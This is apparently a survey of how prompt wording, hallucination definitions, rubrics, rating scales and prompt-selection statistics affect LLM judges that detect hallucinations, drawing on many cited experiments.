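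Gogoulou and colleagues conclude that the word "hallucination" tends to hurt Mixtral-8x22B and some of the Llama models. Llama-3-8B, for example, averaged 0.41 on the three prompts with the word and 0.61 on the three without it. But the wording "logically contradicts" did about as badly as the "hallucination" prompts for both Llama-3-8B and Mixtral-8x22B, so avoiding the word isn't enough. Adding a one-sentence definition, the only difference between prompts 3 and 1, raised Llama-3-70B's score from 0.69 to 0.84 but lowered Mixtral-8x7B's from 0.81 to 0.76.

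Telling the model that it is an AI judge also had mixed effects. It raised Mixtral-8x22B's score from 0.48 to 0.77, but lowered that of GPT-SW3-20B-Instruct, a Scandinavian model, from 0.45 to 0.07 because most of its answers became invalid. For some prompts, GPT-SW3 almost always replied that it was hard to say without more context. Invalid answers also made up a large part of Mixtral-8x22B's errors, so some of its apparent sensitivity to wording comes from failing to answer in the required form.

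A fixed preference for one option can also look like an effect of wording. GPT-SW3-20B-Instruct and EuroLLM-1.7B both scored about 0.45 on most prompts and 0.22 on the "supports" prompt. A model that always chose the same option would show this pattern if that option were correct about 60% of the time, because flipping its answers would make it correct only 40% of the time. The meaning of "supports" therefore probably has little to do with these two models' lower scores on that prompt.

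English prompts usually worked best, even when the texts were in another language. Swedish prompts reduced Mixtral-8x22B's average F1 on Swedish paraphrases from 0.58 to 0.38. In German-to-English translation, translating prompt 3 into German cut Llama-3-70B's score from 0.60 to 0.20. The same model scored 0.87 with a German version of prompt 2, which adds a definition and a role, slightly above its 0.85 with the English version. French prompts improved this model's average on French-to-English translation from 0.74 to 0.80.

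On English paraphrases, nine of the ten models had a gap of at least 0.23 between their best and worst prompts. Llama-3-8B ranged from 0.35 to 0.87 and Mixtral-8x22B from 0.41 to 0.85. Only Mixtral-8x7B, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.86, could reasonably be called stable. The ranges were similar for English-to-German translation, at 0.48 to 0.79 for Llama-3-8B, 0.49 to 0.81 for Mixtral-8x22B and 0.75 to 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B. These scores don't support the abstract's description of performance as "consistent across prompts", even with the few exceptions noted in the text. The experiment has no baseline from repeated runs, but at a temperature of 0.1 and with 119 items, chance could explain a gap of 0.10 but not one of 0.52.

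The models' ranking also depended on the prompt. Llama-3-70B beat Mixtral-8x7B on five of the six prompts but clearly lost on the bare "hallucination" prompt. Llama-3-8B did better with the "supports" prompt than Mixtral-8x7B did with any prompt.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a forced choice between two versions is easier to standardise than the usual task of judging one text. For current models judging single texts, the best evidence is about the definitions in the prompt.

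### Definitions

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a judge prompt defines hallucination as unfaithfulness but the developer wants to catch factual errors. Three small models answered the same 300 questions, which came from three datasets and had short reference answers. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and agreed well with the first (kappa 0.81).

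Seven judges then labelled the same answers with different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as anything the reference doesn't support (the faithfulness definition). Another counted only contradictions and false specific claims (the factual definition). A true detail that the reference lacks, such as Shakespeare's birthplace in an answer about who wrote *Hamlet*, is a hallucination under the faithfulness definition but not under the factual one.

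Adding up the error counts that Valjakka and colleagues report for the three sets of answers gives the following rates, from which d′ can be calculated:

| Judge | Faithfulness definition: recall | False alarms | d′ | Factual definition: recall | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 76% | 1.61 | 88% | 15% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 51% | 1.75 | 84% | 12% | 2.17 |
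| GPT-5-nano | 88% | 34% | 1.55 | 78% | 13% | 1.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 17% | 2.20 | 86% | 11% | 2.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 36% | 1.38 | 66% | 10% | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 56% | 1.03 | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73% | 43% | 0.78 | 35% | 5% | 1.24 |

The factual definition moved every judge's threshold, so all seven flagged fewer answers of both kinds. It also improved discrimination, although Claude Opus 4.7's gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement makes sense because a judge that follows the faithfulness definition treats true and false additions alike, while the human labels separate them. The result doesn't show that the factual definition is better in general, because the faithfulness definition might well have done better if the labels had measured faithfulness. Developers who check summaries against their sources usually want faithfulness.

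A further test supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the added material from a sample of answers, the false alarm rate with the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, with 45 false alarms disappearing and four new ones appearing.

The factual prompt was also more structured than the faithfulness prompt, so the gain could have come from its format. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a terse version of the factual one, and ran both with GPT-5-mini. Switching to the factual definition improved agreement with the human labels whether the prompt was terse or structured. Changing the structure made no detectable difference. An extended version of the factual prompt, with more explicit decision steps, was no better overall. GPT-5-mini's d′ was 2.17 with both versions.

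The results for Llama-3-8B show why it helps to look at threshold and discrimination separately. When the definition changed, its kappa fell on two of the three sets of answers, from 0.37 to 0.30 and from 0.28 to 0.22, so a developer comparing kappas would reject the factual prompt. But its d′ rose, meaning that the judge separated the two kinds of answer better than before. Its threshold, however, had moved so far that it missed about two thirds of the hallucinated answers. The new d′ is rough because it rests on only 26 false alarms. Still, a sensible next step would be to keep the definition and try to lower the threshold, for example by asking for a probability.

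All seven judges had passed a check of the factual rule on simple, artificial cases. Passing such a check therefore doesn't guarantee that a small model will apply the rule well to real answers.

### Rubrics and examples

Unlike a definition, which applies to every item, a rubric can specify what counts as a hallucination in a particular case. Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) measured how much rubrics, examples and other parts of a prompt contribute to a hallucination judge in *MISHAP-Bench*. Their benchmark tests models that answer questions about audio clips, but the judge works on text. It receives the question, the model's response, a written description of the clip and a rubric for that question, and decides whether the response is grounded or hallucinated.

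The questions are designed to mislead. For example, a question about a solo piano recording might ask which violin technique the player is using. A grounded response can correct the mistake or admit uncertainty, so a single reference answer is not enough. Each rubric instead has one sentence describing a hallucinated response and one describing a grounded response. A language model wrote the rubrics, and the researchers revised how it wrote them based on cases where the judge disagreed with people. For instance, if a rubric required an explicit correction, the judge would wrongly flag "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip" as hallucinated.

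Starting from a basic prompt, Soi and colleagues added one component at a time and measured the agreement of the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, with human labels:

1. The rubric gave the largest gain.
2. Six examples with human labels, three grounded and three hallucinated, gave a further gain.
3. Web search made little difference.
4. Revised instructions gave another clear gain.

With everything included, the judge reached a kappa of 0.797 and agreed with people on 90.1% of responses. People agreed with each other more, by 0.08 in kappa and 4.2 percentage points in raw agreement.

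The revised instructions for questions about world knowledge are mostly rules that extend the definition to borderline cases, where two careful readers could disagree. A guess labeled as a guess counts as grounded, and so does mishearing the clip, because the judge checks only for invented knowledge. But describing the contents of a non-existent book counts as a hallucination, even after a disclaimer.

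The researchers also compared three versions of the rubrics and three of the judge prompt:

| Version | Rubrics: kappa | Agreement | Judge prompt: kappa | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.722 | 86.4% | 0.741 | 87.3% |
| 2 | 0.781 | 89.3% | 0.749 | 87.6% |
| 3 (final) | 0.797 | 90.1% | 0.797 | 90.1% |

They conclude that the judge "is not overly sensitive to wording". That is reasonable for these versions, but the best and worst rubrics still differ by 3.7 percentage points, or about 37 responses in 1,000.

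Several features of the design may have exaggerated the gains. The researchers revised the rubrics and instructions by studying disagreements on the human-labelled responses, took the six examples from the same set, and then measured agreement on it. Agreement would probably be lower on new responses. The annotators could also see the rubric while labelling, which would bring their labels closer to those of a judge using it. And because the researchers added the components one at a time, each gain depends on what the prompt already contained. Web search, for example, might have helped more without a rubric.

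Soi and colleagues report only overall agreement, without separating missed hallucinations from false alarms, so it is unclear whether the rubric made the judge better at distinguishing hallucinations from correct answers or mainly corrected its threshold for flagging them. Even so, the rubric's effect fits with the results on definitions, since both parts of the prompt define what counts as a hallucination. A definition has to be written only once, but these rubrics have to be written for every question, which is feasible for a fixed benchmark and much harder for a system that constantly receives new questions.

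### Prompt length and requests for reasoning

Longer prompts usually contain more rules and examples, so length is hard to study on its own. The available experiments are on grading answers against a known correct answer, a simpler task than detecting hallucinations.

In an early test, *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had eleven language models grade answers to 400 trivia questions, using four prompts of 45, 58, 245 and 301 tokens. The two shortest prompts only asked for a verdict, the other two added guidelines, and the longest also included examples. The three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, agreed with people about equally well with all four prompts, improving slightly with more detail. The weaker judges got worse as the instructions grew, perhaps because they couldn't follow so many at once.

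Thakur and colleagues also separated discrimination from threshold, using a simpler model than the one behind d′. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability *P*c and otherwise accepts the answer with probability *P*₊, whatever its quality. The judge then accepts a wrong answer with probability (1 − *P*c)*P*₊ and rejects a right one with probability (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*₊). GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B discriminated equally well, both with a *P*c of 0.87, but Llama-3 70B was more lenient, with a *P*₊ of 0.90 compared with 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo. By these estimates, GPT-4 Turbo would accept 9% of wrong answers and reject 4% of right ones, while Llama-3 70B would accept 12% and reject 1%.

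Newer models show the same separation when the prompt gets longer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models on grading 600 answers to very difficult questions, with the correct answers supplied. Each model used three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons internally before it answers. This gave 60 judge designs and 12,000 verdicts per prompt.

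| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instruction | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with 4 examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 |
| Long, with rules, steps and 14 examples | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |

With the long prompt, the judge accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than with the minimal prompt but rejected three times as many correct ones, while its accuracy barely changed. These counts follow from the paper's figures for leniency, the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer, which fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the long one. For a hallucination judge, the corresponding errors would be missed hallucinations and false alarms.

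The long prompt's stricter criteria, rather than its length, may explain its effect. The prompt told judges to check that the reasoning behind a correct final answer was sound, to reject the whole response if it contained one critical error, and to treat an answer as wrong if any part was missing. A short prompt with the same rules might have had the same effect.

The labels also favour the majority view, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took a verdict as the truth when at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on it. They count 226 rejections under the long prompt as errors, but about 139 of these were on answers they had labelled this way despite some disagreement. The long prompt may have led the judge to notice a real flaw in some of those answers.

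Reasoning effort made almost no difference. Accuracy was 96.5% at medium effort and 96.4% at low effort, and leniency was 69.2% and 66.9%. This is only indirect evidence about sentences like "Let's think step by step", which Microsoft's groundedness prompt uses, because none of these experiments adds or removes a request for reasoning while keeping everything else the same. All ten models reason internally, so such a sentence may be redundant for them, but it could still help a model that otherwise answers immediately.

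Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts and low reasoning effort as a default. The advice suits their task, where the judge has the correct answer and "correct" has a fairly clear meaning. It transfers poorly to hallucination judging because the minimal prompt leaves out the definition of a hallucination, and Valjakka and colleagues show that a judge's results can depend heavily on that definition. In their test, a terse prompt with the right definition worked about as well as a longer one, so a prompt can be short if it includes the definition.

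### Rating scales

In JudgeSense, a five-point scale gave less stable verdicts than a choice between two labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested whether the choice of numbers on a scale changes the average score. They had ten models rate the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences per task on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They then converted all the scores to the 1-to-7 range and compared them with average human ratings.

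For toxicity, changing only the scale could shift a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. Most of this came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, probably because zero looks like "neutral" or "not toxic" although it is the midpoint of the scale. Without that scale, changing the numbers shifted the average toxicity rating by a mean of only 0.07 points. Detailed prompts that explained the scale also reduced the problem. For sentiment, where zero does mean neutral, the scale hardly mattered.

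A hallucination judge could have the same problem. On a scale from −3 for "contradicted" to 3 for "supported", a model might reasonably give zero to an addition that the source doesn't mention, and a program that passes scores of zero and above would then accept the addition. No one has tested this directly, but describing each level in words, as Microsoft's prompt does, is a simple precaution.

Finer scales gave slightly more accurate ratings. The average error was 0.44 points for the scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100, compared with 0.55 for the two seven-point scales. The scale also affected which model ranked best. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three judges of sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. A developer who picks a model using one scale and then deploys it with another may no longer have the best model.

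### When a stronger model helps

Wording sometimes affects stronger models less. In Gogoulou and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the best and worst prompts for English paraphrases was 0.52 for Llama-3-8B and 0.25 for Llama-3-70B. The best judges that Thakur and colleagues tested were also the least affected by prompt length. In both cases, the stronger models could probably interpret vague or awkward prompts as the researchers intended.

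But larger models don't always have smaller gaps. Mixtral-8x22B's gap was 0.44, compared with 0.10 for the smaller Mixtral-8x7B. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests of current models, switching models changed leniency by 23.2 percentage points on average, compared with 18.1 for switching prompts and 2.3 for changing the reasoning effort. Longer prompts made nine of the ten models stricter. DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency fell from 82.6% to 28.9% and GPT-5.5's from 81.6% to 50.0%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's stayed near 97% with every prompt. Gemini's leniency might reflect a bias toward its own model family, since another Gemini model wrote the answers.

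When two prompts define hallucination differently, a stronger model can even increase the difference between their results. In Valjakka and colleagues' tests of three OpenAI judges, the false alarm rate with the faithfulness prompt rose from 34% for GPT-5-nano to 51% for GPT-5-mini and 76% for GPT-5.4. With the factual prompt, all three were between 12% and 15%. The larger models may have applied the faithfulness definition more literally, but the experiment doesn't establish why the rate rose. Claude Opus 4.7, also a leading model at the time, had a rate of only 17% with the same faithfulness prompt. A developer who upgraded from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.4 with that prompt would have seen false alarms rise by about half, and could easily have blamed the new model instead of the definition.

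## Why trying prompts by hand misleads

Many judge prompts come from trial and error. A developer writes a prompt, runs it on some labelled examples, reads a few of the errors, edits the wording and stops when the score looks good.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPDAI at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, describe a careful version of this for the SHROOM competition on hallucination detection, where they came second in one of the two tracks. They rewrote the organisers' instruction and tested it with two, four, six and eight few-shot examples, each with and without a request for reasoning. On the roughly 500 validation examples for that track, the eight combinations scored between 76.6% and 79.2%. They kept the best one, which used eight examples and asked for reasoning. On the other track, three of the seven rejected combinations scored slightly higher than the chosen one.

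Many developers have less data than this. *BiasTrace* (2026), which studied biased reasoning rather than hallucination, checked its judge prompt against 100 human-labelled texts.

### The best score is partly luck

Suppose a judge prompt gives the right verdict on 80% of all the texts it could be given. On a random sample of 100, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so scores of 76% and 84% would be common. If a developer tests ten prompts with this same true accuracy, each on its own random sample of 100, the best score will be about 86% on average, because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean (80 + 1.54 × 4 ≈ 86). The developer would see an apparent six-point improvement even though all ten prompts are equally good.

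The inflation grows with the number of prompts and shrinks as the samples get larger. These are the expected best scores when every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%:

| Examples per prompt | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.3% | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| 400 | 81.1% | 83.1% | 84.5% |
| 1,600 | 80.6% | 81.5% | 82.2% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It occurs whenever people compare alternatives on labelled data and report the best score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it can happen even when nobody trains the model.

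Developers normally score all their prompts on the same examples, which reduces the inflation. An easy sample raises every prompt's score, so it doesn't help one prompt beat another. Only examples on which the prompts disagree can give one an advantage by luck. If any two of the ten equally accurate prompts disagree on a share *d* of the *n* examples, the luck specific to each prompt has a standard deviation of √(*d*/2*n*). With 10% disagreement and 100 examples, that is 2.2 points, and the expected best score is 83.4% instead of 86.2%. In JudgeSense, rewording changed 4.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's factuality verdicts. At that rate, the expected best score would be about 82.3%.

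The inflation disappears completely only if the prompts never disagree, and then the choice of prompt doesn't matter. The winner's score also includes the shared luck, which averages out to zero over many samples but can raise or lower the score by several points in any one sample. Comparing prompts on that sample won't reveal this shift.

When some prompts really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much. If the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of *s* and the specific noise has one of *e*, the real share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is

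*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

With *s* = 2 points and *e* = 2.2 points, the best of ten prompts scores about 4.6 points above the average, but only about 2 of those points reflect a real difference in accuracy. Choosing the top scorer still makes sense, but its score tends to overstate its future accuracy.

Hu and Tang tested the formula on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school math problems. With 16 examples, the winning instruction kept between 1% and 51% of its measured lead on other examples, depending on the setting. The formula's predictions of this share were off by about six percentage points on average across all sample sizes.

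*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives one way to correct the winner's score, which works even when the candidates' scores are correlated. But such a correction also has to account for the losing candidates, and someone who edits a prompt by hand may not have kept those candidates' scores.

### Keeping every edit that raises the score

A developer editing a prompt by hand usually makes a series of small changes, keeping each one if the score rises. Suppose an edit lowers the true accuracy by two points, and the standard error of the measured difference is also two points. The edit will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and the developer will then keep it even though it is harmful. In those cases, the average measured gain will be about one point, which is three points too high.

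Harmful edits were common in Hu and Tang's experiments. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace. Language models wrote the rewrites, and a person who understands the task may do better.

Reusing the same examples can also make a developer reject good edits. If the current prompt's score on those examples is four points too high by chance, an edit that truly adds three points will on average look like a loss of one, unless the examples also inflate the new prompt's score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but it is unclear whether it blocks many real improvements. In the one setting where they drew new examples for every round, the final prompt was no better.

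### Small changes with large effects

Editing by small steps works best when small changes have small effects and separate changes don't interact. Neither holds reliably for prompts.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a field's name. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Part of the median gap is probably noise. With 1,000 examples per task, the best and worst of ten equally good formats would differ by four or five points by chance if their errors were independent, and by less if they were tested on the same examples. Noise can't explain a gap of 76 points, but the scoring method might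 explain part of it. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, and Hua and colleagues blame this method for much of the reported sensitivity.

Formats that worked well for one model often didn't for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B scored at least two points higher than the other with one format, it scored at least two points lower with a different format about 14% of the time.

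Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, found much the same with paraphrased user requests. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request and compared seven models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 54.9% with the best wording of each request and 9.4% with the worst. No single way of phrasing requests would lower the win rate by that much, because the researchers picked the best and worst wordings separately for each request, and some of the gap is probably noise. The worst wording was rarely the same for different models, which is more useful to know when designing prompts. Even within the Llama family, all the models shared a worst wording on only about 2% of requests.

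Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested judges. In the more recent experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, the faithfulness prompt worked far better with Claude Opus 4.7 than with GPT-5.4. On answers written by Mistral-7B, the kappa for agreement with people was 0.69 for Claude and 0.02 for GPT-5.4. A developer who chose that prompt with Claude and then switched to GPT-5.4 would have had a judge whose agreement was barely better than chance.

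Testing one change at a time can mislead because changes interact. In Gogoulou and colleagues' experiment, for example, Llama-3-70B did badly with a bare "hallucination" prompt in German but well with a German prompt that included a definition and a role. A developer who translated the bare prompt first would have abandoned German.

Some tasks are easier to search than others. *SAGE* (2026) measured how far apart two prompts can be before the accuracy of one no longer helps to predict the accuracy of the other, using distances between embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning). That distance was 0.66 on the FiNER task, but only 0.17 to 0.18 on Formula and AppWorld. Small edits are therefore a reasonable strategy on FiNER, but on the other two tasks a prompt only moderately different from a good one could be much worse. All the prompts were among the best found during a search,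 so the pattern may differ for other prompts. A hallucination judge could resemble either kind of task.

Asking a language model to pick the best wording isn't reliable. According to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), models can write variants of a prompt but can't assess which will work best. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) presents prediction as more feasible in general, and treats sensitivity to wording as a statistical pattern that researchers can trace to particular words. Until someone finds such patterns for hallucination judges, developers will have to test their prompts.

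### Criteria that change while people read

People often change their minds about what counts as an error as they read a model's outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) observed this in nine industry practitioners who were evaluating lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets. They used EvalGen, a tool that writes candidate judge prompts and checking programs, then selects those that best match the user's own grades.

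Two participants first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, then wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another became unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had "#Nike". Several went back to change earlier grades, while one twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with previous grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

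The study is small and isn't about hallucination, but the same thing could easily happen with a hallucination judge. A developer might start with the rule "flag anything the source doesn't support", then see a summary that adds that Paris is in France and decide that such additions are fine. If this changes six labels out of 100, the score of an unchanged prompt can move by up to six points. The developer can't compare scores from before and after the change without rescoring the earlier prompts against the new labels.

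Criteria drift can be useful, because people need criteria to grade outputs but often discover those criteria only by grading. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." But the criteria can also shift towards whatever the model already does. Five of the nine participants reinterpreted a criterion to fit the outputs better. Someone editing a judge prompt could do the same after reading the judge's persuasive explanations of its mistakes.

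### Errors in the labels

Even when the criteria are settled, some labels are wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets on factual consistency. Four language models relabelled them, using four prompts each. Where the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers labelled the example again without seeing either label.

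Researchers found errors in 6.2% of the labels for paraphrases, 8.1% for fact verification, 16.9% for summaries and 21.2% for dialogue. The true rates may be higher, because they didn't recheck examples where the models agreed with the original label. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a small model they had trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from second place among nine models to eighth. It had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes, and a prompt tuned on faulty labels could pick up mistakes in the same way.

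*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* reports a similar check with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two people adjudicated cases where the two models and the original label didn't all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. With the new QAGS-C labels, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

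This evidence is weaker than that of Nahum and colleagues because the adjudicators weren't blind. They saw the original label and both models' verdicts, reasons, and the words marked as hallucinated. If the adjudicators couldn't agree, the case was decided by a majority vote in which the models had two of the five votes. But the adjudicators didn't automatically accept the models' verdicts. When GPT alone disagreed with the label, they sided with GPT in only 1 of 12 cases in QAGS-C and 3 of 10 in SummEval.

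In 34 of the SummEval cases, the original label was "consistent" but both models flagged a hallucination, and the adjudicators agreed with the models every time. A developer who treated these as false alarms and edited the prompt until they disappeared would have made the judge miss real hallucinations.

Random label errors do less harm to a comparison of prompts than consistent errors, which raise the score of any prompt that reproduces them. If a share *ε* of the labels is wrong at random, the expected difference in accuracy between two prompts is multiplied by 1 − 2*ε*. With 10% of labels wrong in this way, a true lead of five points shrinks to an expected four, and the better prompt still tends to score higher.

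Automatic labelling can produce consistent errors on a large scale. Valjakka and colleagues tested a model that labels an answer as hallucinated unless a short reference answer entails it. It flagged 468 of the 499 answers that their annotator had found factually correct, mostly because the references were too short to support the extra details in the answers. Tuning a judge prompt on those labels would produce a judge that flags nearly everything.

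### Prompts that nobody reports

When developers publish only their final prompt, readers can't tell how many others they tried or why they stopped. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much freedom this gives an analyst. They ran 37 text-labelling tasks from social science, such as identifying political ideology or misinformation, with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

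At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%. Baumann and colleagues call wrong conclusions caused by the choice of model and prompt "LLM hacking", whether intentional or not.

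The rates are so high partly because each hypothesis had at least 90 chances to produce a wrong result. If an effect doesn't exist, 90 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would give at least one significant result 99% of the time. With only the seven best models, an analyst could still create a false effect for 69.7% of hypotheses and hide a true one for 68.1%. These figures reflect the choice of both model and prompt, so they don't isolate the effect of wording.

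Analysts who aren't trying to get a particular result face a smaller risk, but a randomly chosen combination still led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and about 50% with the smallest.

A company could misuse a hallucination judge in the same way, by trying several judge prompts and publishing the results from the one that makes its own model look best. A developer who expects a new model to hallucinate less could also do this by accident, by editing the prompt only until the judge's results match that expectation. Baumann and colleagues recommend settling the choices before the analysis and reporting results for every combination of model and prompt.

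### What hand work does well

People writing a prompt can include information that a program has no way to find. Wei and colleagues got their biggest gains this way. The organisers' instruction didn't explain the competition's three tasks, so Wei and colleagues added a description of each task and the other information available about it. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 3.4 points in all eight comparisons (four different numbers of examples on each of two tracks). Changing the number of examples or asking for reasoning had smaller and less consistent effects.

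Definitions are the most important information of this kind. Valjakka and colleagues had to choose the factual definition themselves, because a program that scored prompts on the entailment model's labels would have given a higher score to the faithfulness definition. Expert knowledge matters most in specialised fields with few labelled examples. According to the survey *From Instruction to Output* (2026), writing prompts by hand remains attractive in these fields.

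Reading outputs also reveals problems that a score doesn't show. An accuracy score counts a summary with the wrong publication year and one with ten times the correct drug dose as one error each, but a pharmacist would see at once that the second is far more serious. While grading outputs, one participant in Shankar and colleagues' study discovered rules that weren't in the original prompt.

### What automation fixes

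A prompt optimiser is less limited than a person by patience and memory. It can test hundreds of wordings, including combinations of changes that look bad separately, and record each score. It also keeps the labels fixed during the search. But if those labels are wrong or follow the wrong definition, the optimiser will fit the prompt to them, perhaps more closely than a person would.

Optimisers also overestimate the winning prompt's accuracy when they select on a small sample, and testing more prompts makes this worse. The best of 1,000 equally good prompts scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above their true accuracy, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. Keeping the overestimate for 1,000 prompts as small as for ten would take about 4.4 times as many examples.

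In Hu and Tang's automated loops, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on the examples used to select it than on other examples when there were 16 selection examples, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. Two published prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, also overstated their gains, by as much as 26 and 7 points respectively with 16 validation examples. Scoring the first and last prompts of a loop on 64 examples that the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias, but a single estimate of the gain was still typically off by about six points.

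## Selecting from a fixed set of candidate prompts

The simplest way to choose a judge prompt automatically is to collect candidates and have a program find the best one. The candidates can come from colleagues, published work or a language model. The program only chooses which prompt to test on which labelled texts, and doesn't rewrite the prompts.

### The formal problem

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, define this problem for language models in general. For a hallucination judge, let *s* be a source, *x* a text, *y* its human label and *u* a score for each verdict, such as 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The true score of a prompt *p* is

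μ(*p*) = E[ *u*( J(*p*, *s*, *x*), *y* ) ]

The average E is over all the texts the judge will evaluate in use and any randomness in its answers. The goal is to find the prompt with the highest μ among *K* candidates using at most *N* judge calls. Each call gives one noisy observation of μ for one prompt. The loss, known as simple regret, is the difference between the highest μ and the μ of the prompt the program picks, so picking a prompt half a point below the best does little harm.

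Statisticians call this best-arm identification, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler wants to learn which of several machines pays best. In the better-known version of the problem, the gambler wants to win as much as possible while playing. Methods built for that version can waste calls here, because a developer doesn't mind if the judge does badly during testing.

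*Learning with a Budget* (2026) distinguishes two settings. With a fixed budget, the program makes the best choice it can within a set number of tests. With fixed confidence, it keeps testing until the chance of a wrong choice is low enough. The paper also covers options that take different amounts of resources to test. Judge prompts often differ in this way, since a prompt with ten few-shot examples uses many more tokens per call than a one-line instruction.

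### Choosing the score

The program picks the prompt with the highest score, so the developer has to choose how to score prompts first. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for safety violations, but the arithmetic is the same for hallucinations. Of 1,000 texts, 83 were violations. Judge A missed 20 of them and wrongly flagged 133 clean texts, while judge B missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. B scores higher on F1 (0.47 to 0.45) and plain accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

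Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge, and their argument is good for comparing models. If one model's true violation rate is Δ higher than another's, the measured gap is on average (recall − false alarm rate) × Δ. A true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.1 with judge A and 4.9 with judge B. The multiplier, called Youden's J, equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so J and balanced accuracy rank judges identically.

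In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. But the simulation drew each judge's recall and false alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than chance. Rewordings of one prompt differ much less than these judges did, and the choice of metric might matter more or less for them.

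A judge that blocks or releases individual answers has a different purpose, and the right score depends on what each error costs. If a missed hallucination costs *c*ₘ, a false flag costs *c*f and a share π of the texts are hallucinated, the expected cost per text is

π × *c*ₘ × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × *c*f × (false alarm rate)

Applied to the two judges, with a false flag costing 1 unit, the total cost for 1,000 texts is:

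| Share of bad texts | Cost of a miss | Judge A | Judge B | Cheaper judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 1 | 153 | 105 | B |
| 8.3% | 4 | 213 | 213 | tie |
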